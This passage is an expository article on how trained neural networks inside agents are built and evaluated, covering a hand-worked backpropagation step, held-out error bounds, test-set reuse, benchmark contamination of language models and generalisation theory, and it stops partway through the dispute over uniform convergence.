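# Neural networks inside decision-making agents: what generalisation theory says about when to trust them

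## A trained network inside an agent: what it does and how it is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. An agent is a system, such as a driverless taxi or a chess program, that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and affects what it observes next. Many agents now contain at least one neural network, because nobody knows how to write by hand the function that turns camera pixels into "a cyclist, twelve metres ahead". A trained network that does one job inside a larger agent is called a learned component. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to its actions. Engineers may write this rule or training may produce it, and often it is a mix of both.

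People usually decide whether to use a trained network in an agent by looking at its error rate on test cases. How useful that error rate is as evidence depends on what the network does and how it was trained.

### Four jobs for a network

One job is estimating the state of the world. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's own account of its driverless taxis, describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a set of objects with their properties, plus denser numerical summaries for other networks. Planning works largely from that output, so a pedestrian missing from it may also be missing from every later calculation. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that such networks err for two reasons. The signal can be ambiguous, as with a distant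 object in fog at night, and the learned function is imperfect even where the signal is clear.

A network can also predict the consequences of actions. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) trained one on a few hours of unstructured robot play to predict what the robot's camera would show after a given action. A search procedure uses those predictions to test long sequences of actions, and the robot carries out the resulting plan. The team ran the system on three real robot tasks. In a standard test environment for manipulation, it did better than behaviour cloning, in which a network copies human demonstrations. The team also found that the predictions could become unrealistic during planning, and that a second network, which proposes plausible actions, reduced the problem.

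*EmbodiedSkills* (2026), another paper on robot planning, notes that even an accurate prediction leaves open whether the predicted state serves the goal. An agent therefore also needs a way to score its options. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess without human games, a network does this. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the network estimates how the game will end from a given position and assigns a probability to each move. A tree search uses the probabilities to decide which lines to explore and passes the estimates back up the tree, so a move that looked good at first can drop in rank once the search finds a strong reply.

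Finally, the network can output the action itself, as in the robot controller presented in *SelfWAM* (2026). During training, the network learns to predict video of what the robot's movements will lead to, but in use it can skip the video and output only the movement, which keeps it fast. The network's output then goes to the motors with no separate forecast or score in between, unless engineers add one.

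In real systems, one component can have more than one of these roles. Waymo's "world decoder" predicts what other road users will do and also generates the taxi's own path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has deliberately moved from many specialised networks towards fewer, larger ones, with a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so the question of trust applies to it too. Neither post gives an error rate for any of these parts.

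The network's job still matters, because the same error rate does more damage in some jobs than in others. A wrong forecast does no harm if it is about an action the agent never takes, and a wrong score matters only if it changes which option ranks first. When the network chooses the action itself, the agent carries out its mistakes directly.

### An invented hospital

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital agent chooses a drug dose for a patient every hour. The agent contains a network that takes the patient's recent measurements and a candidate dose, and predicts the probability that the dose will cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. A written rule turns the probability into a rating of "safe" or "dangerous", which the agent uses to choose the dose. The developers trained the network on 1,000,000 past cases. A patient stays for two days, so the agent makes 48 decisions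 per stay.

### Supervised learning and the feedforward network

The hospital's developers used supervised learning, which uses pairs (x, y) to find a function that turns inputs into labels. Here x is the input (measurements and dose) and y is the label, the answer the network should have given (1 if the pressure fell dangerously, 0 if it did not). The learning is called supervised because every training example comes with its desired output (MIT course notes, 2024). The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on a case, and in training the developers try to make the average loss over the training cases small.

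The function in question here is a feedforward network: a stack of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer below and hands its own results upwards. A unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a nonlinear function:

output = φ(w₁·in₁ + w₂·in₂ + … + b)

In the inner, or "hidden", layers, φ is commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the last layer, the choice of φ depends on the task. For a yes-or-no label it is usually the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1 that can be treated as a probability.

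The network needs the nonlinearity because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers could compute nothing more than one layer can. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives a small example, the rule "if x then y, else z", where all three are true or false (1 or 0). No single weighted sum of x, y and z can separate the true cases from the false ones, but a weighted sum of two ReLU units can. One unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only when x and y are both true, and the other computes max(0, z − x), which is 1 only when z is true and x is false. Applying a sigmoid to −5 plus ten times each unit's output then gives the right answer to within 0.7%.

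A person chose those weights. When the textbook used training to find weights for the same rule, one hidden unit came out as roughly max(0, 2.47x + 0.00002y − 2.74z + 2.74), and other runs gave quite different numbers. The trained network works, but even with a handful of weights it is hard to see why. People can rarely read the weights as they would read a program, which is the main reason the case for a learned component depends so heavily on its measured behaviour.

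A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on an interval if the layer is wide enough. So some settings of the weights almost certainly give a good function for the hospital, but a vast number of others give bad ones. Knowing what a network could represent in principle therefore doesn't help much, because its performance depends on which settings training reaches.

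### One training step, by hand

The smallest network that still has the essential parts has one input, one hidden ReLU unit, one sigmoid output and no biases. In this example, the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is −1, and the label is 1. In the invented hospital, that label would mean the pressure did fall.

Training starts with a forward pass, which runs the network as in ordinary use. The hidden unit gives h = max(0, 0.5 × 2) = 1. The output unit receives z = −1 × 1 = −1, and the sigmoid turns this into p = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269, so the network gave a probability of about 27% to an event that happened.

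The next step is to compute the loss. For a yes-or-no label, this is usually the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true answer. Here it is −ln 0.269 ≈ 1.313. The loss is 0 if the network gives the true answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

The backward pass, or backpropagation, uses the chain rule, starting from the output, to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. With a sigmoid and log loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is the prediction minus the label, 0.269 − 1 = −0.731. The second weight multiplies h, which is 1, so the derivative for that weight is −0.731 × 1 = −0.731. For the first weight, the chain rule multiplies −0.731 by the second weight (−1), the slope of the ReLU (1, since its input was positive) and the network's input (2),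 which gives −0.731 × −1 × 1 × 2 ≈ 1.462.

The update moves each weight a small distance against its derivative. With a step size of 0.1:

- first weight: 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.462 ≈ 0.354
- second weight: −1 − 0.1 × (−0.731) ≈ −0.927

A second forward pass with the new weights gives h ≈ 0.708, z ≈ −0.656 and p ≈ 0.342, and the log loss falls from 1.313 to 1.074.

The first weight went down, although the output needed to go up to match the label. The hidden unit feeds the output through a negative weight, so reducing the unit's value raises the output, and the chain rule accounts for this sign. After one step the network is still wrong, because its output of 34% is below a half. If the hidden unit's input had been negative, the ReLU's slope and output would both have been zero, and this case would have changed neither weight.

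### From one step to a trained network

Backpropagation is used because it needs relatively little computation. One alternative is to nudge each weight separately and rerun the network, but with a million weights, that takes a million forward passes for one update. Backpropagation instead reuses intermediate results. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) gives the method's take-home message as the fact that computing all the derivatives takes about as much work as computing the output.

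With 1,000,000 training cases, even that is too much work for every step. Stochastic gradient descent therefore draws a few cases at random (a batch), averages their derivatives and moves the weights on the strength of this rough estimate. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, his lecture notes for a graduate course at New York University, derives when a noisy step still helps. If α is the step size, G the true gradient over all the training cases, g the estimate from the drawn ones, and L a limit on how quickly the gradient can change, then the expected change in the loss is at most

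−α‖G‖² + α²(L/2)·E‖g‖²

As the step size α shrinks, progress falls in proportion to α and the harm from noise in proportion to α², so small enough steps reduce the loss on average. Near a minimum, G is almost zero and little but noise remains, so the steps have to get even smaller. Most practitioners use a variant such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, based on the recent history of its derivatives. Cho attributes much of deep learning's success to such methods, but admits that this is folk wisdom.

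Nothing in the training procedure indicates when to stop. The loss on the training cases generally keeps falling, but past some point the network may be fitting accidents of those particular cases. Developers therefore set aside a validation set, save copies of the network during training, and keep the copy that does best on that set. They also use it to choose everything else that gradient descent does not set, such as the step size or the number of layers. Because the validation set was used to select the network, it no longer gives an unbiased measure of that network's performance. Cho therefore insists that the figure developers report come from a separate test set, used for neither training nor validation.

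*Feedforward Neural Networks* illustrates the stopping problem with results from a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units and ten outputs. This gives it 407,050 weights and biases, nearly seven for every training image, and why it does not simply memorise the images is a separate puzzle. After five passes through the data, its accuracy was 98.4% on the training images and 97.0% on the test images, with log losses of 0.21 and 0.68. Fifteen more passes raised the test accuracy to 97.7% but made the test log loss much worse, because the network was far more confident when it was wrong.

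When to stop training therefore depends on how the agent uses the output. The extra training helps an agent that only needs the most likely digit, but hurts one that weighs probabilities against the harm each error would cause, as a dosing agent should. A developer who used those 10,000 test images to decide when to stop would have turned them into a validation set.

### What speaks for each choice

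The first assumptions come from the architecture, meaning the number, width and type of the layers. Plain layers of the kind described above assume very little about the input, so Cho considers them the safe default when nothing is known about its structure. Often something is known. For instance, the list of a patient's other medicines is a set, and a network whose output cannot depend on the order of the list does not have to learn to ignore it. This is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A true assumption reduces the amount of data needed, but a false one produces an error that no amount of data will remove. This would happen here if the order in which the patient received the medicines did matter.

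Gradient descent cannot use the error count (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) as its loss. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips an answer, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction in which to move. The standard loss for categories is the log loss, or its version for many categories, the cross-entropy, which slopes everywhere. Squared error is common for quantities. As a result, the quantity that training reduces differs from the one people later report, and the two can even move in opposite directions, as they do for the MNIST network.

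Regularisation refers to methods that discourage a network from relying too heavily on its particular training cases. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and stopping training early has a similar effect. Some choices that look purely computational, such as batch size, may also regularise the network. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found lower test error with smaller batches on two standard sets of small images. Too much regularisation prevents the network from fitting even the real pattern, and developers usually find the right amount by trial and error on the validation set.

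By default, every training case counts equally, and this may be the default that matters most when an agent's decisions have serious stakes.

### Why the average neglects rare and costly cases

Suppose that 1,000 of the invented hospital's 1,000,000 training cases come from patients with a rare heart condition. Some change in the weights would raise the loss by 1, a large amount, on each of those cases and lower it by an unnoticeable 0.002 on each of the other 999,000. This adds 1,000 to the total loss and subtracts 1,998, so the average loss falls and gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. The National Academies describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that statistical learning reaches a low overall error rate by giving up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

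Besides the problem of rarity, the log loss doesn't account for how harmful a mistake is. The loss is 2.303 both when a network gives a 10% probability to a fall that happens and when it gives 90% to a fall that doesn't. In the hospital, the first mistake endangers a patient, while the second leads to a needlessly cautious dose.

Cost-sensitive learning changes how much each case counts in training. If each of the 1,000 heart cases counts ten times, the change above loses 10,000 and gains 1,998, so training no longer makes it. But somebody has to know in advance which cases deserve the extra weight, and the weighting adds no information about those cases. Weighting by label also distorts the probabilities. If dangerous outcomes count ten times as much as safe ones, the output that minimises the loss for a dose with a true risk of 1% is about 9%. A developer can correct for this, but only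 if the user of the network knows about the weighting.

The National Academies' report proposes that developers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each according to the harm at stake, and collect enough data to meet it. This makes a learned component much more expensive to build, and it requires a good catalogue of scenarios.

### Language models, and where supervised learning ends

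The first and largest stage of training a language model is supervised learning. The input is a stretch of text, the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and that token. Backpropagation and gradient descent work as described above. Many people prefer the term "self-supervised" because the labels come from the text itself and not from human annotators. Since each label is only what some writer put next, a low error is evidence that the model predicts text well, but not that the text is true or its advice sound.

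Later stages often use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is no stored correct output to compare the answer with. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a learner that finds good behaviour by trial and error, without a fixed set of labelled data. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof first learned to imitate proof steps from libraries of human-written proofs and was then trained with reinforcement learning.

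AlphaZero's training is only partly ordinary supervised learning. As *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) explains, each update fits the network to targets in the usual supervised way, with cross-entropy for the move probabilities and squared error for the predicted result. But the targets come from the program's own searches and games, so the positions it trains on change as the network changes. The arithmetic of the update is the same as in the hospital example, but most of the theory about errors on new cases assumes a fixed source of cases, which AlphaZero doesn't have.

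### Four kinds of error and the assumption that connects them

"The error rate" of a network can refer to several things, and much confusion about trust comes from sliding between them.

| Kind of error | What it is | Can anyone compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | Share of the training cases that the network gets wrong | Yes, exactly |
| Population error | Probability of error on a new case from the same source as the training cases | No; one can only estimate or bound it |
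| Held-out error | Error on cases kept out of training and model selection | Yes, exactly |
| Deployment error | Error on the cases that the agent meets in use | Only afterwards, and only where the true answer comes to light |

The generalisation gap is population error minus training error. A network that has memorised its training cases can have zero training error and a large gap.

In the invented hospital, the developers held out 10,000 cases for testing. The network rated a dangerous dose safe in 20 of them, or 0.2% of all cases, though this figure would vary somewhat with a different sample of 10,000. The share of dangerous doses it missed depends on how many there were. It missed 2% if 1,000 of the doses were dangerous, but 20% if only 100 were, and the 0.2% figure is the same in both cases. That figure also excludes safe doses that the network rated dangerous.

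The held-out error estimates the population error on the assumption that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one unchanging source. This assumption is standard in supervised learning. Rosasco, in *Statistical learning theory*, defines supervised learning as minimising the expected loss under an unknown distribution, given a sample of independent draws from that distribution. Cho makes the same assumption about future cases and concedes in a footnote that it is "certainly not true in reality but is a reasonable starting point".

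Hospital data could easily violate the assumption that cases are independent. Two consecutive hours from the same patient are nearly identical cases, and at 48 decisions per stay, a million cases would come from only about 21,000 stays. If hours from one stay landed in both the training and the held-out data, the held-out error would make the network look more accurate than it is. Moving from population error to deployment error also requires the source of cases to stay the same once the agent is running. The training cases record doses that doctors chose, but the agent will choose its own and may settle on combinations that no doctor would have tried. Part of the deployment error also can't be measured, because when the network rates a dose dangerous and the agent withholds it, nobody finds out whether the rating was right.

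### Average-case and worst-case claims

Even if every assumption held, 0.2% would only describe how often the network errs on average across the whole source of cases, not which cases it gets wrong. A network that errs on a random 1 case in 500 has an error of 0.2%, but so does a network that is always wrong about one type of patient who makes up 0.2% of cases and never wrong about anyone else. A patient of that type would have a 1 in 500 chance of being misjudged by the first network and would always be misjudged by the second.

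A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set. We can make one about the "if x then y, else z" network because it has only eight possible inputs. According to the textbook, the trained version is within 1% of the right answer on the worst of them. This claim requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. Checking every input is infeasible for the hospital's network, which would have 10⁴⁰ inputs if it took twenty measurements with a hundred possible values each.

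The National Academies' report finds that existing methods of mathematical proof cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large, deep networks. They are therefore too limited to replace the enumeration, which leaves testing. Testing covers only the inputs tried, and extending the results to inputs between them requires assuming that an input between known cases should get an answer between theirs. The report concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their statistical basis discounts rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Without such guarantees, a particular network may still perform very well in a particular place, but the case for it has to rest on evidence about that network and that place.

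## Measuring the error on data held back from training

The most direct evidence about a particular network is a count of its errors on cases that nobody used to build it. In the invented hospital, the network made 20 errors in 10,000 such cases. The developers can use that count to calculate an upper limit on the population error without any theory of neural networks.

### Why errors on fresh cases behave like coin flips

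Suppose the network's population error is p. If the weights are already fixed and the test cases are i.i.d., each case is a separate draw with probability p of an error, like the flip of a biased coin. The number of errors in m cases then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of k errors or fewer is

Bin(m, k, p) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of m. The mean number of errors is mp and the standard deviation is √(mp(1 − p)), as Hsu (2023), in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, sets out. A network with a population error of exactly 0.2% would therefore make 20 errors in 10,000 cases on average, give or take about 4.5. The number of weights and the training method appear nowhere in the formula, so the same calculation works for a network with fifty weights, a network with a trillion, or a rule that someone wrote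 by hand.

The developers know k and must work backwards to p. The exact upper limit, called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. With δ = 5%, the limit for 20 errors in 10,000 is about 0.29%. At that error rate, the expected count is 29, and a count of 20 or lower would occur in about one test in twenty. At 0.4%, a count that low would occur in fewer than one test in two thousand.

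Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives a short proof that this limit is valid. Whatever the true error rate p is, the probability that the number of test errors is low enough to put the limit below p is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the limit is therefore at or above p with a probability of at least 95% over the draw of the test cases.

### The Hoeffding bound

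A looser version fits on one line and makes it easier to see how the limit depends on m. It starts from the fact that, for any λ > 0, "k errors or fewer" is the same event as "e^(−λ·errors) is at least e^(−λk)". By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. Since the cases are independent, the mean of e^(−λ·errors) is a product of m identical factors, which gives

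Bin(m, k, p) ≤ e^(λk)·(p·e^(−λ) + 1 − p)ᵐ

Write q = k/m for the observed error rate, and suppose it is below p. The best choice of λ then turns the right-hand side into e^(−m·KL(q‖p)), where

KL(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is zero when q = p. Its second derivative in q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is never less than 4, so KL(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)². Setting e^(−2m(p − q)²) equal to δ and solving for p gives the Hoeffding bound: with probability at least 1 − δ,

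p ≤ q + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

For the hospital, the square root is 1.22 percentage points and the limit is 1.42%, almost five times the exact limit. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last step, which uses 4 for a second derivative that is about 500 at an error rate of 0.2%. Stopping one step earlier gives 0.33%. Langford recommends computing the exact limit, which any computer can do instantly. He also warns against the common practice of assuming that the error count follows a bell curve, because the resulting interval is far too narrow near zero errors and has no width at zero.

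### What the 0.29% describes

The limit applies to one set of weights and one source of cases. If the hospital retrains the network next month, the new weights need a new test. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) points out that population error is the same quantity as the "probability of failure on demand" in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, provided that each kind of case comes up as often in the test as it does in use. The paper interprets the i.i.d. assumption as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment".

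The error measured on held-out data is also an average over all cases. If only 100 of the held-out doses were dangerous and the network missed 20 of them, the exact upper limit on its error for dangerous doses would be about 28%. To make a claim about a particular group of cases, a developer has to count the errors and the cases in that group.

Under those conditions the method is very general. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) uses the same binomial limit in control engineering to bound how often a system leaves its predicted region. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues want the case for certifying obstacle detection on driverless freight trains to include a residual error probability with an upper confidence limit.

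### Picking the best of many networks

The proof assumes that the developers chose the network without looking at the test cases. Suppose instead that they train 100 networks, test them all on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best. If each network has a population error of 0.3% and their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically make about 17 errors. The exact limit for 17 errors is 0.26%, which is below the true error of 0.3%.

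The union bound repairs this. The probability that at least one of k limits fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failing, so computing each limit with δ/k in place of δ keeps the total at δ. With 100 networks, the limit for 17 errors becomes 0.35%, which does cover the true 0.3%. For 20 errors in 10,000 the correction looks like this:

| Networks compared | Exact limit | Hoeffding limit |
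|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29% | 1.42% |
| 100 | 0.39% | 2.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.48% | 2.67% |

The correction for comparing k networks is small because it grows only with the logarithm of k. But the team has to know k, including abandoned runs, and few teams keep such a record. It is usually easier to choose a network on the validation set and use the test set only for that network.

### Using the same test again and again

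The union bound also requires the developers to list their candidates before they see any scores. In practice each attempt builds on the scores of earlier ones, which can inflate the final score much more. For example, someone could submit 1,000 lists of random answers to 10,000 yes-or-no cases, reverse every list that scores below half, and then take a majority vote of the lists on each case. The vote will typically score about 60%, although it would be right only half the time on new cases. For 1,000 networks listed in advance, the Hoeffding bound allows for a score only 2.2 points above the true accuracy.

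Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, therefore splits its hidden cases into two parts. One determines the public ranking during the competition, and the other determines the final ranking. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) mentions numerous posts on Kaggle's forums about public scores that turned out to be inflated. Scores on smaller tests can be inflated more. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. With that many scores on so few tasks, the Hoeffding bound allows for a score to be inflated by 25 points even if nobody learned anything from the scores.

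These are worst cases, and developers seem to do much better in practice. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions in which the two scores differed widely, but it picked out the ones with the largest differences, so they may well be exceptions. A team can check for overfitting by comparing its usual score with its score on cases it has never used.

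### The replication of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) made that comparison for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and labelling instructions as the originals. Then they ran a decade's worth of published models on the new sets.

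Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain drops this large, since the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 10,000 images extends at most about one point either way.

Recht and colleagues found that later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones. If years of test-set reuse had caused the losses, later models should have lost more, because their designers had had more time to tune them to the old images. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. They concede that reuse could still have reduced every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which their design can't detect.

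Their explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To test this on ImageNet, they built three versions of the new set from the same pool of photographs. Each version required a different number of paid annotators to agree with an image's label. They also removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on one version, −3.2 on another and +2.1 on the third.

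Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then explained why the version meant to match the original was harder. The replication had matched old and new images on the share of annotators who accepted the label, but it estimated that share from only about ten annotators per image. The candidate pool contained more doubtful images than ImageNet did, and some got in because their estimates were too high by chance. With 40 annotators per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point gap unexplained.

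Test-set reuse and all other differences together account for the remaining few points. A small, unintended change in how people collected the images did far more harm than a decade of competition on the same test. It moved the error by several times the width of the confidence interval, which covers only random variation in sampling from one source.

### Test cases that leak into training

The ImageNet researchers could be fairly sure that the models had not trained on the test images, but nobody can assume this for language models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists how test questions get into training text: through copies of the benchmark's files, through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, through later training on similar question sets, and sometimes on purpose. Searching the training text for exact copies of the questions will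 miss paraphrases.

Even a little leakage can distort the measured error. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately added copies of a mathematics benchmark to the training text of small language models. With just one copy, a model reached a lower loss than the estimated minimum for uncontaminated training with unlimited computing power. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models.

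*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in four public base models (language models that have been through only the first stage of training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. If the model then wrote out another test item that was not in the input, in full and with the correct answer, they counted that item as leaked. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9%.

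The researchers then marked every leaked item as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This marking is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. The method can also be too lenient, because a model may have trained on items it doesn't recite.

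Changing the test items slightly can also reveal the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. This is weaker evidence than recitation, because the altered tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises benchmark makers to keep some items private for later use, and warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

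### Wrong labels

A test counts disagreements with the labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose that 30 of the hospital's 10,000 held-out labels are wrong, perhaps because a cuff slipped and recorded a fall in pressure that never happened. A perfect network would appear to make 30 errors. A network with 20 disagreements could have a real error rate on those 10,000 cases anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5%. The upper end is a concern if the same faulty cuffs supplied the training data, because the network may have learned to reproduce their mistakes, which the test would count as correct answers.

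Developers often recheck only the cases where the network and the label disagree. For yes-or-no labels, this can lower the error count but never raise it. A fair check also needs someone to relabel a random sample of the cases where the two agree, without seeing the network's answer.

### Many records of one patient

Langford calls independence the only assumption in his theory that nobody can verify. It is false in the hospital, because the 10,000 held-out cases could come from as few as 208 stays of 48 hours each. A network that misjudges a patient at noon will probably misjudge the same patient at one o'clock.

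Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. If each group contains b cases and the correlation between errors within a group is ρ, then

effective sample size = m / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

With b = 48, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number of cases from 10,000 to about 1,750 and raises the upper limit from 0.29% to roughly 0.5%. At a correlation of 1, the effective number is 208, the number of stays. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among reliability researchers that dependence between successive cases hardly matters when failures are rare, but ask for more studies. Dependence would matter in the hospital if the few errors came in clusters.

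The developers can check this by sorting the 20 errors by patient. Errors from twenty different patients would suggest little clustering, whereas errors from only five would mean that the developers had really observed five failures. They could then count stays instead of hours. Five stays with an error out of 208 give an exact upper limit of about 5% of stays, assuming only that the stays are independent of one another. All of a patient's records also have to be on the same side of the split between training and test data.

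## What the training data alone can guarantee

A low training error doesn't by itself show that a network will be accurate on new cases, since the network can achieve one by memorising its training cases. The hospital's developers trained on 1,000,000 cases and held back 10,000 for testing. If they could guarantee the network's accuracy on new cases from its training error alone, they could train on all the cases and would have about a hundred times as much evidence.

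The coin-flip argument for held-out cases works only if the network is fixed before the cases are drawn. In training, the cases come first, and gradient descent picks weights that fit them. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the training error is then no longer an average of independent draws. The usual fix is to find a correction that holds for every network that training could have produced, including the one it did.

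### Corrections for a whole class of networks

The simplest correction uses the number of possible networks, N. It comes from the same union bound that covered picking the best of 100 candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the N networks satisfies

population error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where n is the number of training cases. N is always finite, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. Suppose the invented dosing network has 25 million weights of 32 bits each. That makes 800 million bits and 2^800,000,000 possible networks. With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 1,665 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous.

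Many settings of the weights give the same answers, so the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is based on patterns of answers instead. It is the largest number d for which the networks in the class can label some set of d cases in all 2^d possible ways. The rule "dangerous if the dose is above t" allows infinitely many values of t, but its VC dimension is only 1, because no t makes the smaller of two doses dangerous and the larger one safe. The correction is of the order of √(d·ln n / n), which for this rule and a million cases is about 0.4 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor.

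Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit pure noise on the actual training inputs. Give each case a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and write the network's answers h(xᵢ) as +1 or −1 too. The complexity is then

R(H) = average over the coin flips of the largest value, over all h in the class H, of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·h(xᵢ)

R(H) is near 0 if no network in the class can follow the coin flips, and 1 if, for every sequence of flips, some network in the class matches it. The version of the bound in Wilson adds 2R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the training error.

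### The random-label experiment

In 2016 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained large, standard image networks on images whose labels they had replaced with random ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the networks reached perfect training accuracy but could do no better than guess on new images. The same architectures do well on new images when they train on the true labels.

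This makes corrections that depend only on the class of networks and the inputs too large to be useful. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so a network that has memorised random labels has a training error of 0 and a population error of 90%. Any valid correction must therefore be at least 90 points. The VC and Rademacher corrections don't depend on the labels, so they are just as large for a network trained on the true ones. For a yes-or-no question like the hospital's, the same reasoning shows that the correction must be at least 50 points.

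Norm-based bounds can in principle tell the two networks apart, because they use the norms (sizes) of the trained weights. The correction typically multiplies together a norm for each layer, which limits how much that layer can stretch its input. The product is then divided by √n and by the margin, a measure of how clearly the network separates right answers from wrong ones. The product can far exceed √n. Ten layers that can each triple their input give about 59,000, while √n for a million cases is 1,000. Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as vacuous by orders of magnitude, and according to Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, they are vacuous even for relatively small networks.

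### The dispute over uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training and population error for every network in a class at once. One response to the random labels is to shrink the class to the networks that training produces from ordinary data. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence bounds can fail even for this smaller class.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's main example, each case contains a clear signal that determines the label, plus random noise spread over a great many other inputs. A simple classifier learns the signal but also keeps a trace of the noise in each training case. The noise in a new case is unrelated to those traces, so their effects mostly cancel out and the classifier is almost always right. If the noise in every training case is reversed while the signals and labels stay the same, the new data set is exactly as probable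 as the original, but the same classifier gets every case in it wrong because the traces now count against the correct labels. A uniform bound has to cover every combination of probable classifier and probable data set, so it must allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between error on the data set and population error, even though the classifier's population error is close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained to distinguish two nested spheres.

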